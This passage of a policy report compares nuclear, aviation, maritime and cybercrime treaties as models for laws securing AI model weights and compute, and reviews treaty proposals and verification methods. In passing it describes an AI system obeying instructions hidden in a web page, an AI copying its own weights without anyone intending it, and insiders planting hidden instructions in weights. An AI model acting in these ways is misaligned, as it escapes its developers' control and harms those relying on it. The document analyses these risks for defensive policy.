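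These proposals would still leave states free to ignore the advice. The IAEA sends foreign experts to review countries' physical protection, and has carried out more than 100 of these reviews since 1996. But a state has to request a review, and only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities have done so in the past five years.

### Insiders in the IAEA's guidance

According to NTI, nearly every documented nuclear theft or act of sabotage whose details are known involved an insider. The 2011 recommendations define insiders as individuals with authorised access to nuclear facilities, or to material in transport, who could attempt theft or sabotage or help an outsider do so. The recommendations contain little guidance on protecting against insiders, which the IAEA covers in a separate guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*.

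The guide distinguishes a passive insider, who only supplies information, from an active one, who takes part and may or may not be willing to use violence. It also describes an unwitting insider, who doesn't know that someone else is exploiting them. Preventive measures, such as background checks, escorts for visitors and limits on who knows what, reduce the number of people who could become a threat and the opportunities they have. Protective measures detect, delay and respond to an insider who has begun to act.

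Governments have gone further than the recommendations. More than two dozen, including most of those with weapons-usable material, have endorsed a joint statement that commits them to set up programmes against insider threats. After the sabotage at Doel-4, Belgium expanded surveillance and made wider use of rules that require two or even three people to be present. Investigators never identified the saboteur, but they discovered that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria.

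The nuclear definition of an insider, like CISA's, covers only people, so an AI law would have to adjust it. An AI system that obeys instructions hidden in a web page behaves much like an unwitting insider, and the same limits on access would help against both.

### What AI law can borrow

This history is a practical reason to include facilities from the start. The first draft of the CPPNM, in 1977, covered facilities, but the negotiators took them out, and nearly forty years passed before the treaty required anyone to protect them. National legislatures can usually move faster than treaty conferences, but a legislature that starts with weights and plans to add data centres later may not return to the subject until after an attack.

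An AI law could also define sabotage to include acts that create danger but have not yet caused harm, as the nuclear definition does. The reporting rule in California's SB 53 applies only after a death or injury. A reporting rule based on the nuclear definition would cover someone who stole a copy of a dangerous model but had not yet used it.

Current AI laws mostly concern what happens before an attack. The nuclear convention's duty to reduce the consequences of sabotage is a precedent for also requiring backups and recovery plans.

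The most useful feature to borrow is probably the split between the treaty and the recommendations. The treaty names assets and acts, which change slowly. The recommendations describe attackers and methods, and the IAEA can revise them without parliamentary ratification. The treaty's preamble acknowledges that the recommendations will change from time to time. An AI law could impose firm duties to protect against theft and sabotage, and leave the specific measures to a technical standard such as RAND's controls for SL3. A duty to apply those measures as far as is reasonable would accommodate small developers without weakening the duty itself.

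This arrangement works for nuclear power largely because operators need a licence. A regulator can make the IAEA's advice a condition of the licence, inspect the site and close it if the operator doesn't comply. In Europe and the United States, developers generally don't need a licence to train an AI model. An AI law that borrowed the nuclear recommendations without the licensing would need another way to enforce them, such as fines or a duty to pass an audit.

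### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear security depends on knowing how much material there is. An operator can discover a theft of plutonium by weighing and counting what remains, but copying model weights leaves the original unchanged. Nuclear accounting is imperfect too, which narrows the difference. NTI notes that nearly all known thefts of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium involved material in bulk, mostly powder, and that such losses can be harder to detect. Still, a nuclear operator can always take stock again, while a developer has only its records of who opened the file and what left the network, which a skilled thief may have altered. The register of storage devices required by the European Code of Practice helps control authorised copies but won't include a thief's copy.

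Recovering stolen weights is harder still. The danger from a plutonium theft is over once police find the stolen container with its contents intact, but if they find a stolen hard drive with a model's weights on it, they can't know whether there are other copies, some of which the thief may have sold. Nobody could therefore be sure of having fulfilled a duty to "locate and recover" stolen weights. The law could instead require the developer to tell the government quickly which model was stolen and what it can do. Cloud companies could then watch for customers running it, and potential targets could prepare. A duty to recover makes more sense for stolen chips, which the thief can't copy.

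The nuclear convention also rests on the assumption that governments are mostly on the same side. Its members promise to return stolen material and warn one another of sabotage, which is reasonable if the likely culprit is a terrorist whom all of them fear. But the most likely thief of a leading AI model may be a member state, and a government whose own intelligence service had stolen the weights would not help to return them. The same problem is emerging in nuclear security, where NTI now lists deliberate attacks by states on nuclear sites among the main concerns. The convention's provisions on cooperation were written for non-state threats, so an AI treaty could rely on similar provisions only for criminals and terrorists.

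Civil and military use would also be hard to separate. A state can keep its military plutonium in separate buildings under separate rules, but a company may sell the same model to hospitals and an army and serve both from one data centre. The nuclear wording excludes any facility that contains military material, so if an AI treaty copied it, a single defence contract might exempt the whole data centre. The treaty could instead exclude systems that a government owns and runs for military purposes, while still covering commercial copies of the same model.

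Harm is the hardest thing to define for AI. The CPPNM can define sabotage in terms of radiation because physicists can measure a dose and doctors broadly agree on what it does to people. The treaty's table of nuclear material has lasted since 1979, and the amendment changed only two of its footnotes. AI has no such agreed unit. The state laws count deaths and dollars, the European Act counts the calculations used in training, and company policies use tests of what a model can do. Each measure leaves something out. A count of deaths is little help in judging a model before anyone has used it, and a count of calculations becomes a less reliable guide as training methods improve.

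A definition of sabotage that copied the nuclear one but replaced radiation with danger to life would exclude an attack that wiped out customers' data or ruined a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, much as the convention may exclude the damage at Doel-4. But if the definition covered every kind of harm, it would include a disgruntled technician unplugging one server.

A better approach might be to define sabotage by the act alone and apply the duty only to listed assets. A regulator would decide which models and data centres were important enough to list, and could revise the list as models improved. Operators would then know before an attack whether the duty applied to them, and a court wouldn't have to guess how many people a corrupted model might have hurt.

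## How did aviation, maritime and cybercrime treaties add new threats?

States widened the nuclear convention by amending a single text. In aviation they adopted a new treaty or protocol each time attackers used a method that the existing ones didn't cover. They expanded maritime law in a similar way, but in fewer steps. But the main cybercrime treaty defined hacking so broadly in 2001 that its members haven't yet needed to add new hacking offences.

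These are mainly criminal law treaties. They require states to punish certain acts and to prosecute or extradite suspects, so they are more useful as examples of how to describe a new threat than of how to defend against one.

### Aviation

Hijackings became common in the late 1960s, and in December 1970 a conference at The Hague adopted a convention against the unlawful seizure of aircraft. It covered people who used force or threats to take control of an aircraft in flight. But the Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, a legal commentary, points out that only a person on board could commit the offence. The convention therefore did not cover someone who hid a bomb in the luggage and stayed at the airport.

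In February 1970 a bomb brought down a Swissair flight, killing all 47 people on board. In September 1971 states adopted a second convention, in Montreal, to cover sabotage. The convention made it an offence to destroy an aircraft in service, plant a destructive device on one, damage navigation facilities or endanger a flight by passing on false information.

The Montreal convention protected aircraft but not the people waiting to board them. In a paper published by the Commonwealth, Canada and four other countries cited a bombing at Tokyo's Narita airport in June 1985 and attacks at the Rome and Vienna airports that December as "new forms of violence". States added the *1988 Protocol for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts of Violence at Airports* (Centre for International Law, 1988), which covers serious violence against people at an international airport, and damage to its buildings or disruption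 of its services, if the act endangers safety there.

These words were broad enough to worry at least one government. ICAO's *Protocol for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts of Violence at Airports*, the UN civil aviation agency's list of parties, records that the Netherlands would treat violence as an offence only if the weapon and the place put the public or air travellers at risk. Without that limit, a fight between two acquaintances in a terminal might have become an international offence.

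After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ICAO's assembly ordered a review of whether the existing conventions could deal with new threats, according to the law-journal article *Will the new ICAO-Beijing instruments build a Chinese wall*. The review led to two treaties, adopted in Beijing in September 2010. *September 11 Inspired Aviation Counter-Terrorism Convention and Protocol Adopted* (Van der Toorn, 2011) describes one as replacing the Montreal convention and the other as amending the Hague convention.

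The older treaties already covered seizing or destroying an airliner. They did not clearly cover a pilot who sprayed poison over a city from his own aircraft and landed safely, because he would not have seized or damaged an aircraft or hurt anyone on board. The *Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Relating to International Civil Aviation* (2010), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, covers him because it prohibits both using an aircraft to cause death, serious injury or serious damage and releasing dangerous substances from one. His act is the aviation equivalent of insider misuse, and the drafters dealt with it by making harmful use of the asset an offence.

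They also dealt with hackers. The Centre for International Law's *2010 Protocol Supplementary to the 1970 Convention* (2010) extends the hijacking offence to anyone who seizes or controls an aircraft "by any technological means", and drops the condition that the offender be on board. The offence now applies from the start of preflight preparation until 24 hours after landing, rather than only while the aircraft's doors are closed for a flight. The new convention defines navigation facilities to include "signals, data, information or systems", so a defendant can't argue that he interfered only with data.

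The phrase "by any technological means" would be useful in AI security obligations because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Its breadth is safe in the Beijing Protocol because the offence still requires someone to seize or control an aircraft, which courts can recognise whatever the method.

The Beijing convention is harder to apply where its terms are vague. One offence is carrying on an aircraft any "software or related technology" that significantly contributes to making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A courier who flew abroad with the stolen weights of a model capable in biology, intending them for a weapons programme, might well commit this offence. Sending the same file over the internet would not be covered, because the offence requires transport by aircraft.

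When Russia joined in 2022, it limited this offence to items covered by treaties and export-control arrangements to which it belongs, or by the control lists in its own law. A Russian court could therefore convict the courier only if one of those covered model weights. Other states might limit a broad reference to "dangerous models" in an AI treaty in the same way. That would make the law clearer but let each government decide how much to protect.

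### Ships and their cargo

In October 1985 four Palestinian gunmen seized an Italian cruise ship, the *Achille Lauro*, and killed an American passenger. The law of piracy did not fit the case well, because piracy normally involves one ship attacking another for private ends, while these men had boarded as passengers and made political demands. The next month the assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a resolution on preventing such attacks, according to IMO's *Maritime Security*.

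In March 1988, a conference in Rome then adopted the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation, known as SUA. The convention borrows heavily from the aviation treaties. It covers seizing a ship, violence on board that endangers it, destroying it, planting destructive devices and damaging navigation facilities. A separate protocol adopted at the same time covers fixed platforms such as oil rigs, which aren't ships. A state could accept the convention without the protocol, much as a legislature can protect model weights without protecting data centres.

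The convention treated a ship mainly as a target. After September 2001, governments also worried that terrorists might use one as a weapon or to move materials for weapons. States adopted new protocols in October 2005. Marine Link's *Amendments to SUA Convention Adopted* (2005) lists new offences that include using certain weapons against or from a ship and using the ship itself to cause death or serious injury. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, published a description that also included transporting terrorists, or cargo meant for programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. The protocol sets out how one state may board another's ship at sea to search for such cargo, normally with the consent of the state where the ship is registered.

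The transport offences were the larger change, because they apply long before an attack and to people who may never commit violence. An AI treaty could similarly cover brokers who pass on stolen weights. If it punished only the theft, a dealer who bought the weights from the thief and sold them to a terrorist group might escape punishment. Under the SUA protocol, a carrier commits an offence only if it knows what the cargo is or what it is for, depending on the item. A similar condition would protect a cloud company that unknowingly stored a stolen model among its customers' files.

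### States bound by different versions

A state that has joined a treaty isn't bound by a later protocol or replacement unless it accepts that too. If it doesn't, the older version stays in force for that state.

| Treaty | Adopted | Time until in force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague convention (seizure) | December 1970 | 10 months | About 185 |
| Montreal convention (sabotage) | September 1971 | 16 months | 190 |
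| Airport protocol | February 1988 | 17 months | 178 |
| Beijing convention (aircraft as weapons) | September 2010 | Nearly 8 years | 56 |
| Beijing protocol (technological seizure) | September 2010 | Just over 7 years | 57 |
| SUA convention | March 1988 | 4 years | More than 160 |
| SUA protocol (weapons and transport) | October 2005 | Nearly 5 years | More than 50 |

The figures for the Beijing treaties are as of May 2025. Comparing ICAO's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* with its *Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Relating to International Civil Aviation* suggests that about 134 states have accepted the 1971 sabotage convention but not its replacement. They include the United States and the United Kingdom, which signed the Beijing convention the day it was adopted but still hadn't ratified it. Twelve parties to the 1971 convention, including Indonesia and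 Venezuela, never joined the airport protocol either.

The delay was partly because the Beijing treaties needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, whereas the Hague convention, as the Commonwealth notes, needed only ten. But the tenth state didn't join the Beijing convention until December 2014, so requiring only ten would still have meant a wait of more than four years. Governments were probably in less of a hurry because most of what they feared was already a crime under their own law or the older treaties.

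Two states that have accepted different versions normally owe each other only what both have accepted. The United States has joined the airport protocol but not the Beijing convention, which also covers attacks at airports. Zimbabwe joined the Beijing convention in 2024 but never joined the protocol. The only one of these sabotage treaties they share is therefore the 1971 text, which doesn't cover an attack in a terminal. France and Zimbabwe are both in the Beijing convention, so they do have obligations to each other over such attacks.

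States can also join one new treaty without the other. ICAO's *Protocol Supplementary to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure* lists India and Saudi Arabia, which haven't joined the Beijing convention. They have accepted the offence of hijacking by technological means, but not the separate offence of using an aircraft as a weapon.

Even countries that join the same version of a treaty can disagree about their obligations to each other. Türkiye declared that the Beijing treaties wouldn't oblige it to deal with countries with which it has no diplomatic relations. Cyprus, one of those countries, objected that this declaration defeated the treaties' purpose.

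The differences between the lists matter less in practice than they appear to, because a state can punish more than a treaty requires. American law makes violence at international airports a crime and lets prosecutors charge some people who committed it abroad and later came to the United States. A suspect could also be extradited under another agreement.

Having states bound by different versions would be a bigger problem in a treaty that required them to protect AI assets. A fugitive can be prosecuted under whichever law applies where he is caught, but a developer can choose where to store its weights. If some states accepted only a duty to prevent theft, a developer could store a copy of its model in one of them and avoid the cost of protecting that copy against sabotage. Members that accepted the wider duty could forbid their developers to send weights to countries without equivalent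 protection. The original nuclear convention already bars exports of nuclear material without similar assurances of protection.

The 2005 SUA protocol shows how long an older version of a treaty can remain in force. The protocol took effect after only twelve states, the last of them Nauru, had ratified it, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Maritime security set for boost with entry into force of 2005 Protocols* (2010). States are still joining one at a time. It took effect for Somalia on 24 September 2026, almost 21 years after its adoption, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*.

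### Broad definitions of cybercrime

In May 2000 a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread around the world by email and caused damage that some estimates put in the billions of dollars. Investigators traced it to a student in the Philippines, but prosecutors had to drop the case because the country had no suitable law when he released the worm. Extradition was usually impossible unless the act was a crime in both the country requesting the suspect and the country where he was found.

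The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, was already drafting a treaty to close such gaps. This treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. About 80 states have joined, including the United States and many others outside Europe.

The convention doesn't list viruses, worms or other methods of attack. It requires states to make these acts crimes when someone commits them intentionally and "without right", which broadly means without permission or another legal justification:

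- illegal access, meaning entering all or part of a computer system;
- illegal interception, meaning using technical means to capture data during a private transmission;
- data interference, meaning damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing computer data;
- system interference, meaning seriously hindering a computer's operation by entering, altering or deleting data.

The Council's explanatory report says the drafters chose technology-neutral language so the offences would apply to future technologies. This has worked well. Most ransomware, for example, involves illegal access followed by interference with data, so states needed no new treaty when criminals began to use it widely. The convention has gained two protocols, on racist and xenophobic material and on cooperation and electronic evidence, but neither changed the hacking offences.

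Broad offences can also cover people who mean no harm. A researcher who tests a company's system for flaws without permission may be guilty of illegal access even if she reports what she finds. The convention lets states narrow the offence, for instance by requiring dishonest intent, and prosecutors can decline minor cases. But explicit legal protection would give researchers more certainty.

Some governments rejected the Budapest convention because they hadn't taken part in writing it. Russia, which also objected to its rules on obtaining data across borders, led the campaign for a UN treaty. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and it had far fewer at the end of 2025.

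The UN convention's provisions on hacking closely follow those of the Budapest Convention. It adds offences such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. It also requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of other serious crimes. Human-rights groups fear that repressive governments could use this requirement against journalists and political opponents. Any supplementary protocol must wait until the convention has at least 60 parties, so widening it may take many years.

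Broad definitions don't solve the problem of states accepting different treaties. The United States is a party to the Budapest convention but did not sign the UN convention in Hanoi. China signed the UN convention but has never joined the Budapest one. The two leading AI powers therefore had no cybercrime convention in force between them at the end of 2025.

### Copying and altering model weights

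Model weights easily fall within the Budapest Convention's definition of computer data, which covers information in a form that a computer can process. The table shows how the convention's offences apply to copying and altering weights, first by an outsider and then by an employee.

| Event | Illegal access | Data interference |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks in and copies the weights | Yes | No: the data stay unchanged |
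| An employee with access copies the weights | Doubtful | No |
| An outsider breaks in and alters the weights | Yes | Yes |
| An employee with access makes an unauthorised change | Doubtful | Yes, though a state may require serious harm |

The convention has no general offence of copying data. An outsider who steals weights commits a crime by breaking into the system or intercepting the file in transit. An employee with permission to open the file can argue that his access was authorised, whatever he did with the file afterwards. The United States Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money, and the court held that he hadn't broken the federal hacking law because his job entitled him to use the database.

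An employee who copies weights may still be guilty of stealing trade secrets, as Linwei Ding was for copying Google's files, but trade secret laws differ between countries.

The UN convention's offence of "theft or fraud" may not cover an employee who copies a developer's weights. The offender must cause a loss of property through specified means, such as altering data, interfering with a computer or deceiving someone through one. After the employee copies the weights, the developer still has them. A court might treat the loss of secrecy as a loss of property, but the text doesn't make that clear.

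Altering weights is easier to prosecute, because the offence of data interference depends on whether the person had permission to make the change. An employee whose job includes editing a model commits the offence if he adds a hidden instruction without authority. Proof may be difficult in states that have opted to require serious harm, because tampering like that in the medical experiment described earlier might leave no evidence of harm until a patient suffered.

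The table assumes a human culprit. If an AI system copies its own weights and nobody intended it to, prosecutors have nobody obvious to charge under the convention. Someone who deliberately used the system to commit the theft would still be guilty. A merely careless developer would probably commit none of these offences, because they all require intent.

### Why an offence doesn't require anyone to guard

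The preamble to the Montreal *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (1971) says that its punishments are "for the purpose of deterring such acts". Deterrence depends on the attacker fearing prosecution, so it may work on an employee with a career to lose, but it does little against a suicide bomber or an intelligence officer whose government won't extradite him. The Beijing convention also excludes much of what armed forces do, so it helps least against some of the most capable attackers.

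The offences in the Budapest Convention, like other criminal offences, place no duty on the victim. A party to the convention may limit the offence of illegal access to cases in which the offender gets past a security measure, which gives developers some reason to have one. But if a simple password is enough for a prosecution, the limit gives them no reason to protect weights against attacks by states.

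The Beijing and Budapest conventions treat companies mainly as possible offenders. Under the Beijing convention, a state may hold a company liable if one of its managers commits an offence in that role. The Budapest convention requires states to hold a company liable if poor supervision allowed an employee to commit an offence for the company's benefit. That rule could cover a developer whose engineer stole a competitor's weights, but not the competitor's failure to prevent the theft.

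The conventions do mention prevention. Parties to the Beijing convention must "endeavour to take all practicable measures" to prevent the offences, and must share relevant information if they have reason to believe someone will commit one. The UN cybercrime convention has a chapter on prevention, but it too mostly obliges governments only to try. These clauses bind states rather than companies, and their wording would make it hard to prove that a state had done too little.

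Passengers go through security checks because governments adopted separate technical standards for airports and airlines. Ships and ports also have their own security code. Adding "theft of model weights" or "sabotage of AI data centres" to a list of crimes would therefore not require developers to protect the weights or data centres well.

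## Does any international instrument require AI weights and compute to be secured?

Outside European Union law, no international instrument appears to require anyone to secure model weights or the data centres that run them. Companies have made two sets of voluntary promises on the subject, and the main binding treaty on AI barely addresses it. Researchers have proposed stronger treaties, but most would do more to help governments monitor one another than to prevent theft and sabotage.

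### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers. The official text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), offers only "voluntary guidance". The code's sixth action calls for security controls including "physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards across the AI lifecycle", as quoted in TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*.

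This wording covers more than the American state laws do, because physical security can include protecting a data centre against arson, and a model's life cycle begins long before its weights are finished. But the code doesn't specify how capable an attacker developers must be able to stop, so a company that could stop only amateurs might still claim to follow it.

Since February 2025, developers have been able to use a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to report how they apply the code. The questions cover, among other things, how developers limit access to unreleased weights and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. About twenty organisations published answers in the first round. The OECD doesn't audit the answers, so outsiders can use them to compare what developers claim but not to check whether the claims are true. A developer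 that never replies faces no penalty.

Sixteen companies made a narrower promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They agreed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its own *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

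The Seoul wording leaves out data centres and training data. It also commits companies only to "invest", which they can do without making their weights any safer. And it covers only a company's own weights. Anthropic accused several companies in 2026 of distilling its Claude models, including MiniMax, one of the later signatories. Even if the accusation is right, MiniMax wouldn't have broken this promise.

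The signatories report on themselves. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but some missed the deadline. They may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The frameworks have no common format, and nobody was appointed under the commitments to check them.

### The Council of Europe's convention and the US–China dialogue

The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The closest it comes to a security duty is an article requiring each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable AI systems. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security, so a government could comply without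 requiring any developer to secure its weights.

Exemptions remove much of the convention's remaining coverage. It doesn't apply to national defence, and parties needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It mostly leaves out research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, so it would rarely cover an unreleased model. Each party can either apply the convention's obligations to private companies that aren't acting for a public authority or address the risks by other means. The convention needed five ratifications to enter into force and didn't have them by the end of 2025.

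The negotiators wrote the convention to protect people from the ways others use AI, not to prevent model theft, although a stolen model may later threaten the same people.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November. No public account appears to show that the channel or the dialogue has dealt with the security of weights or compute. The channel could be useful after a theft or sabotage, if only to let one government deny responsibility before the other retaliates, but it doesn't oblige anyone to secure weights or compute.

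### Security audits in a conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", which would apply to developers whose models exceed a training compute threshold set by government AI safety institutes. In the proposals they reviewed, the lowest thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, so the choice would determine whether the treaty covered a handful of companies or many. Ideally, the treaty would include military models, and they think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

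Developers above the threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and risk management. This proposal addresses theft more directly than the other treaty proposals discussed here. Scholefield and colleagues cite the risk that hackers obtain source code, weights or training data, but they don't specify which attackers a developer must resist or whether auditors would check for vulnerability to sabotage. Their precedent is cybersecurity inspections at American nuclear power plants, where sabotage is a central concern, so auditors who followed it closely would cover sabotage as well as theft.

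The consequences of failing a security audit are less clear. If a safety institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, including a risk of malicious use, its government would have to ensure that development paused. Poor security makes malicious use more likely, but the proposal ties the power to pause to tests of the model. A developer with poor security could therefore argue that it should be allowed to continue because its model had passed. A treaty would need to state explicitly that poor security can be grounds for a pause.

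Accredited private firms could carry out the security audits. Scholefield and colleagues point to research suggesting that such audits are well established in other risky industries and are less likely than model tests to require sensitive information. The second claim seems doubtful for AI, because an auditor's list of a developer's weak points would be very useful to a thief. The treaty would therefore have to place a security duty on the auditors too.

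The audits also might not give rivals much confidence in each other. Scholefield and colleagues expect that each institute may be able to run the most intrusive model tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, and that institutes would need to recognise one another's results. If security audits worked the same way, the American government would receive a certificate from a Chinese auditor, and vice versa. This would protect secrets well, but each government would have to decide how far to trust the other's certificate.

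### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest version of MIRI's plan to halt superintelligence development. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit some models had already passed, and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits through a technical body.

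The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a facility that its government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Governments would register the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips and would normally give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

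The table sets out what the main articles would do about thieves and saboteurs.

| Part of the draft | What it requires | Effect on theft and sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Training (Article IV) | Reports in advance; access to code and data; copies of the model on request | Creates more copies of the weights to protect |
| Chips (V and VI) | Declared sites; a register; custody records on request; tracking from the factory | Makes stolen or diverted chips easier to notice |
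| Use of chips (VII) | Monitoring on site, for example by inspectors and cameras; possibly remote shutdown | May put off intruders, but a saboteur could attack the shutdown system |
| Research (VIII and IX) | A ban on sharing prohibited research; secure handling of accidental discoveries | Keeps some dangerous know-how from spreading |
| Information and inspections (X) | Confidential handling of what inspectors learn | Guards against leaks by the inspectors themselves |
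| Model tests (XIII) | Tests at the technical body's sites or at monitored clusters | Keeps weights from other members unless the owner agrees |

None of the draft's fifteen articles requires a government to protect weights from outside thieves or data centres from saboteurs, and Article XII permits sabotage as a means of enforcement. Two appendices come closest. One recommends better security for AI projects, to keep models from terrorists and rogue states, as a step governments could take today. The other calls for physical security at the declared sites to prevent unauthorised access and the diversion of chips. Guards there would also stop some thieves and arsonists, but the draft does not require reserve power or backups in another region.

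The omission matters because a thief who has finished weights doesn't need a large training run. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training exceeded the limit in their proposed ban. Their agreement would let people keep using these models, and with no better ones allowed, the closed ones would become more attractive to steal.

MIRI would probably reply that these models aren't the main danger. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that ordinary use of existing systems didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. But they accept that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control its use as well as its training. It would then be odd to supervise every declared data centre but leave the security of the weights to the developer. Anyone who negotiates such an agreement later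 than its designers hoped should therefore add a duty to secure weights.

Some of the draft's supervision could make security worse. The technical body could ask for copies of a model during and after a supervised training run, and each copy could also be stolen. The body would have to maintain "robust security practices", but the draft doesn't define them. It would also have to pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Article XIII would stop members from obtaining models they didn't train, and a final text should make clear that this rule overrides the duty to share. The version on If Anyone Builds It is more protective, since its agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation.

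Concentrating chips has a similar drawback. Fewer sites are easier to guard, but a saboteur also needs to hit fewer of them. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because members could more easily disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement, but it would also help a terrorist.

### Proposals modelled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many proposals for an international AI agency take the IAEA as their model. IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether a government is diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges most of its members to accept these inspections. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) and IAEA recommendations separately cover protection against thieves and saboteurs. An AI treaty that copied only the NPT would therefore require inspections but would not require anyone to guard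 weights or compute.

Accounting and security overlap a little. A government that must account for every kilogram of plutonium is more likely to notice a theft. A register of chips would help in the same way, but it would not help detect the copying of weights.

Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed do include security. One, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, combines an international compute limit with security requirements for developers. Another, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international organisation certify whether countries meet common standards, including on security. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This could give a government a commercial reason to make its developers secure, and inspectors might need to examine its regulator more than the developers' servers. The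 scheme would work only if the large markets took part, because losing access to small ones would matter little.

Several other proposals would move the most dangerous work into one international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's treaty would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10^23 operations, and Miotti and Wasil suggest a Multinational AGI Consortium for those above 10^24. One laboratory could afford protection that twenty companies could not each afford. But its staff would come from many countries, and some would probably report to their own intelligence services. Members would have to protect the weights from each other as well as from outsiders, for whom the laboratory would be an exceptionally valuable target.

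### Inspection and secrecy

Inspection can conflict with security because inspectors need to see things that security staff must keep secret. The SL5 draft would admit only vetted staff to its shielded weight enclaves. MIRI's agreement would require American and Chinese inspectors to be present at a supervised training site and approve the run in writing before it began. They would check the code but couldn't take away data or storage devices, though they could still remember a clever training method after they left.

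Other parts of the agreement raise the same problem. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and might use the interviews to recruit them. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers, and confidentiality agreements couldn't prevent protected reports. These are sensible ways to expose a secret project, but they also give a rival a lawful reason to take in an employee who knows a great deal. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

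Espionage may be the hardest case. The agreement would forbid members to interfere with one another's "national technical means", an arms-control term for satellites and other methods of monitoring from a distance. Its definition includes cyber capabilities. An American agency might, for example, hack into a Chinese data centre to look for a banned training run. The agreement covers only monitoring that is consistent with its own terms and with international law, but an operator who finds an intruder in the network can't tell whether the intruder came to verify or to steal. Members must also avoid deliberate concealment that impedes verification, and radio shielding could look like such concealment. A treaty that included both inspection and security would need to exempt ordinary defences from these rules.

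Arms control offers a partial model for limiting what inspectors learn. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories and weigh or x-ray some of the vehicles that left, but they couldn't enter the factories. An AI treaty could use several methods to limit what inspectors learn.

| Method | What it could establish | What it might expose | Maturity |
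|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Little that spies can't already see | Usable now for very large sites; doubtful for about 1,000 chips |
| Cameras, seals and visits | That chips stay in place, or stay switched off | The layout and routines of the site | Routine for nuclear material |
| Slow connections between chips | That a cluster can run models but not train large ones | Almost nothing about the model | Feasible with 2025 methods; new training methods could defeat it |
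| Repeating declared computations | That the operator described its work honestly | Code and data, unless the check happens in a sealed system | At the research stage |
| Monitoring features inside chips | What kind of work a chip is doing | Depends on the design; a flaw could admit hackers | Not yet secure against states |

The last two methods matter most for reconciling inspection with secrecy, and they are the least ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good monitoring features inside chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought development would still take two to five years. Scholefield and colleagues also rank hardware-based methods as the least feasible kind of verification, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial records.

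Until better methods exist, MIRI's draft would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't establish. An inspector can confirm that a machine is off without learning anything about the model, but few companies would agree to protect their secrets this way. The draft also allows for less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. That would reassure armies and intelligence agencies, but their sites are where a rival would most expect cheating.

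A member that suspects another could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The inspection would need consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The *If Anyone Builds It* version requires only a majority of a fifteen-member council. Requiring consensus gives the two leading powers more control over their secrets, while majority voting gives other members better evidence, and it is hard to see how one rule could do both.

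### Would rivals accept a common duty against theft?

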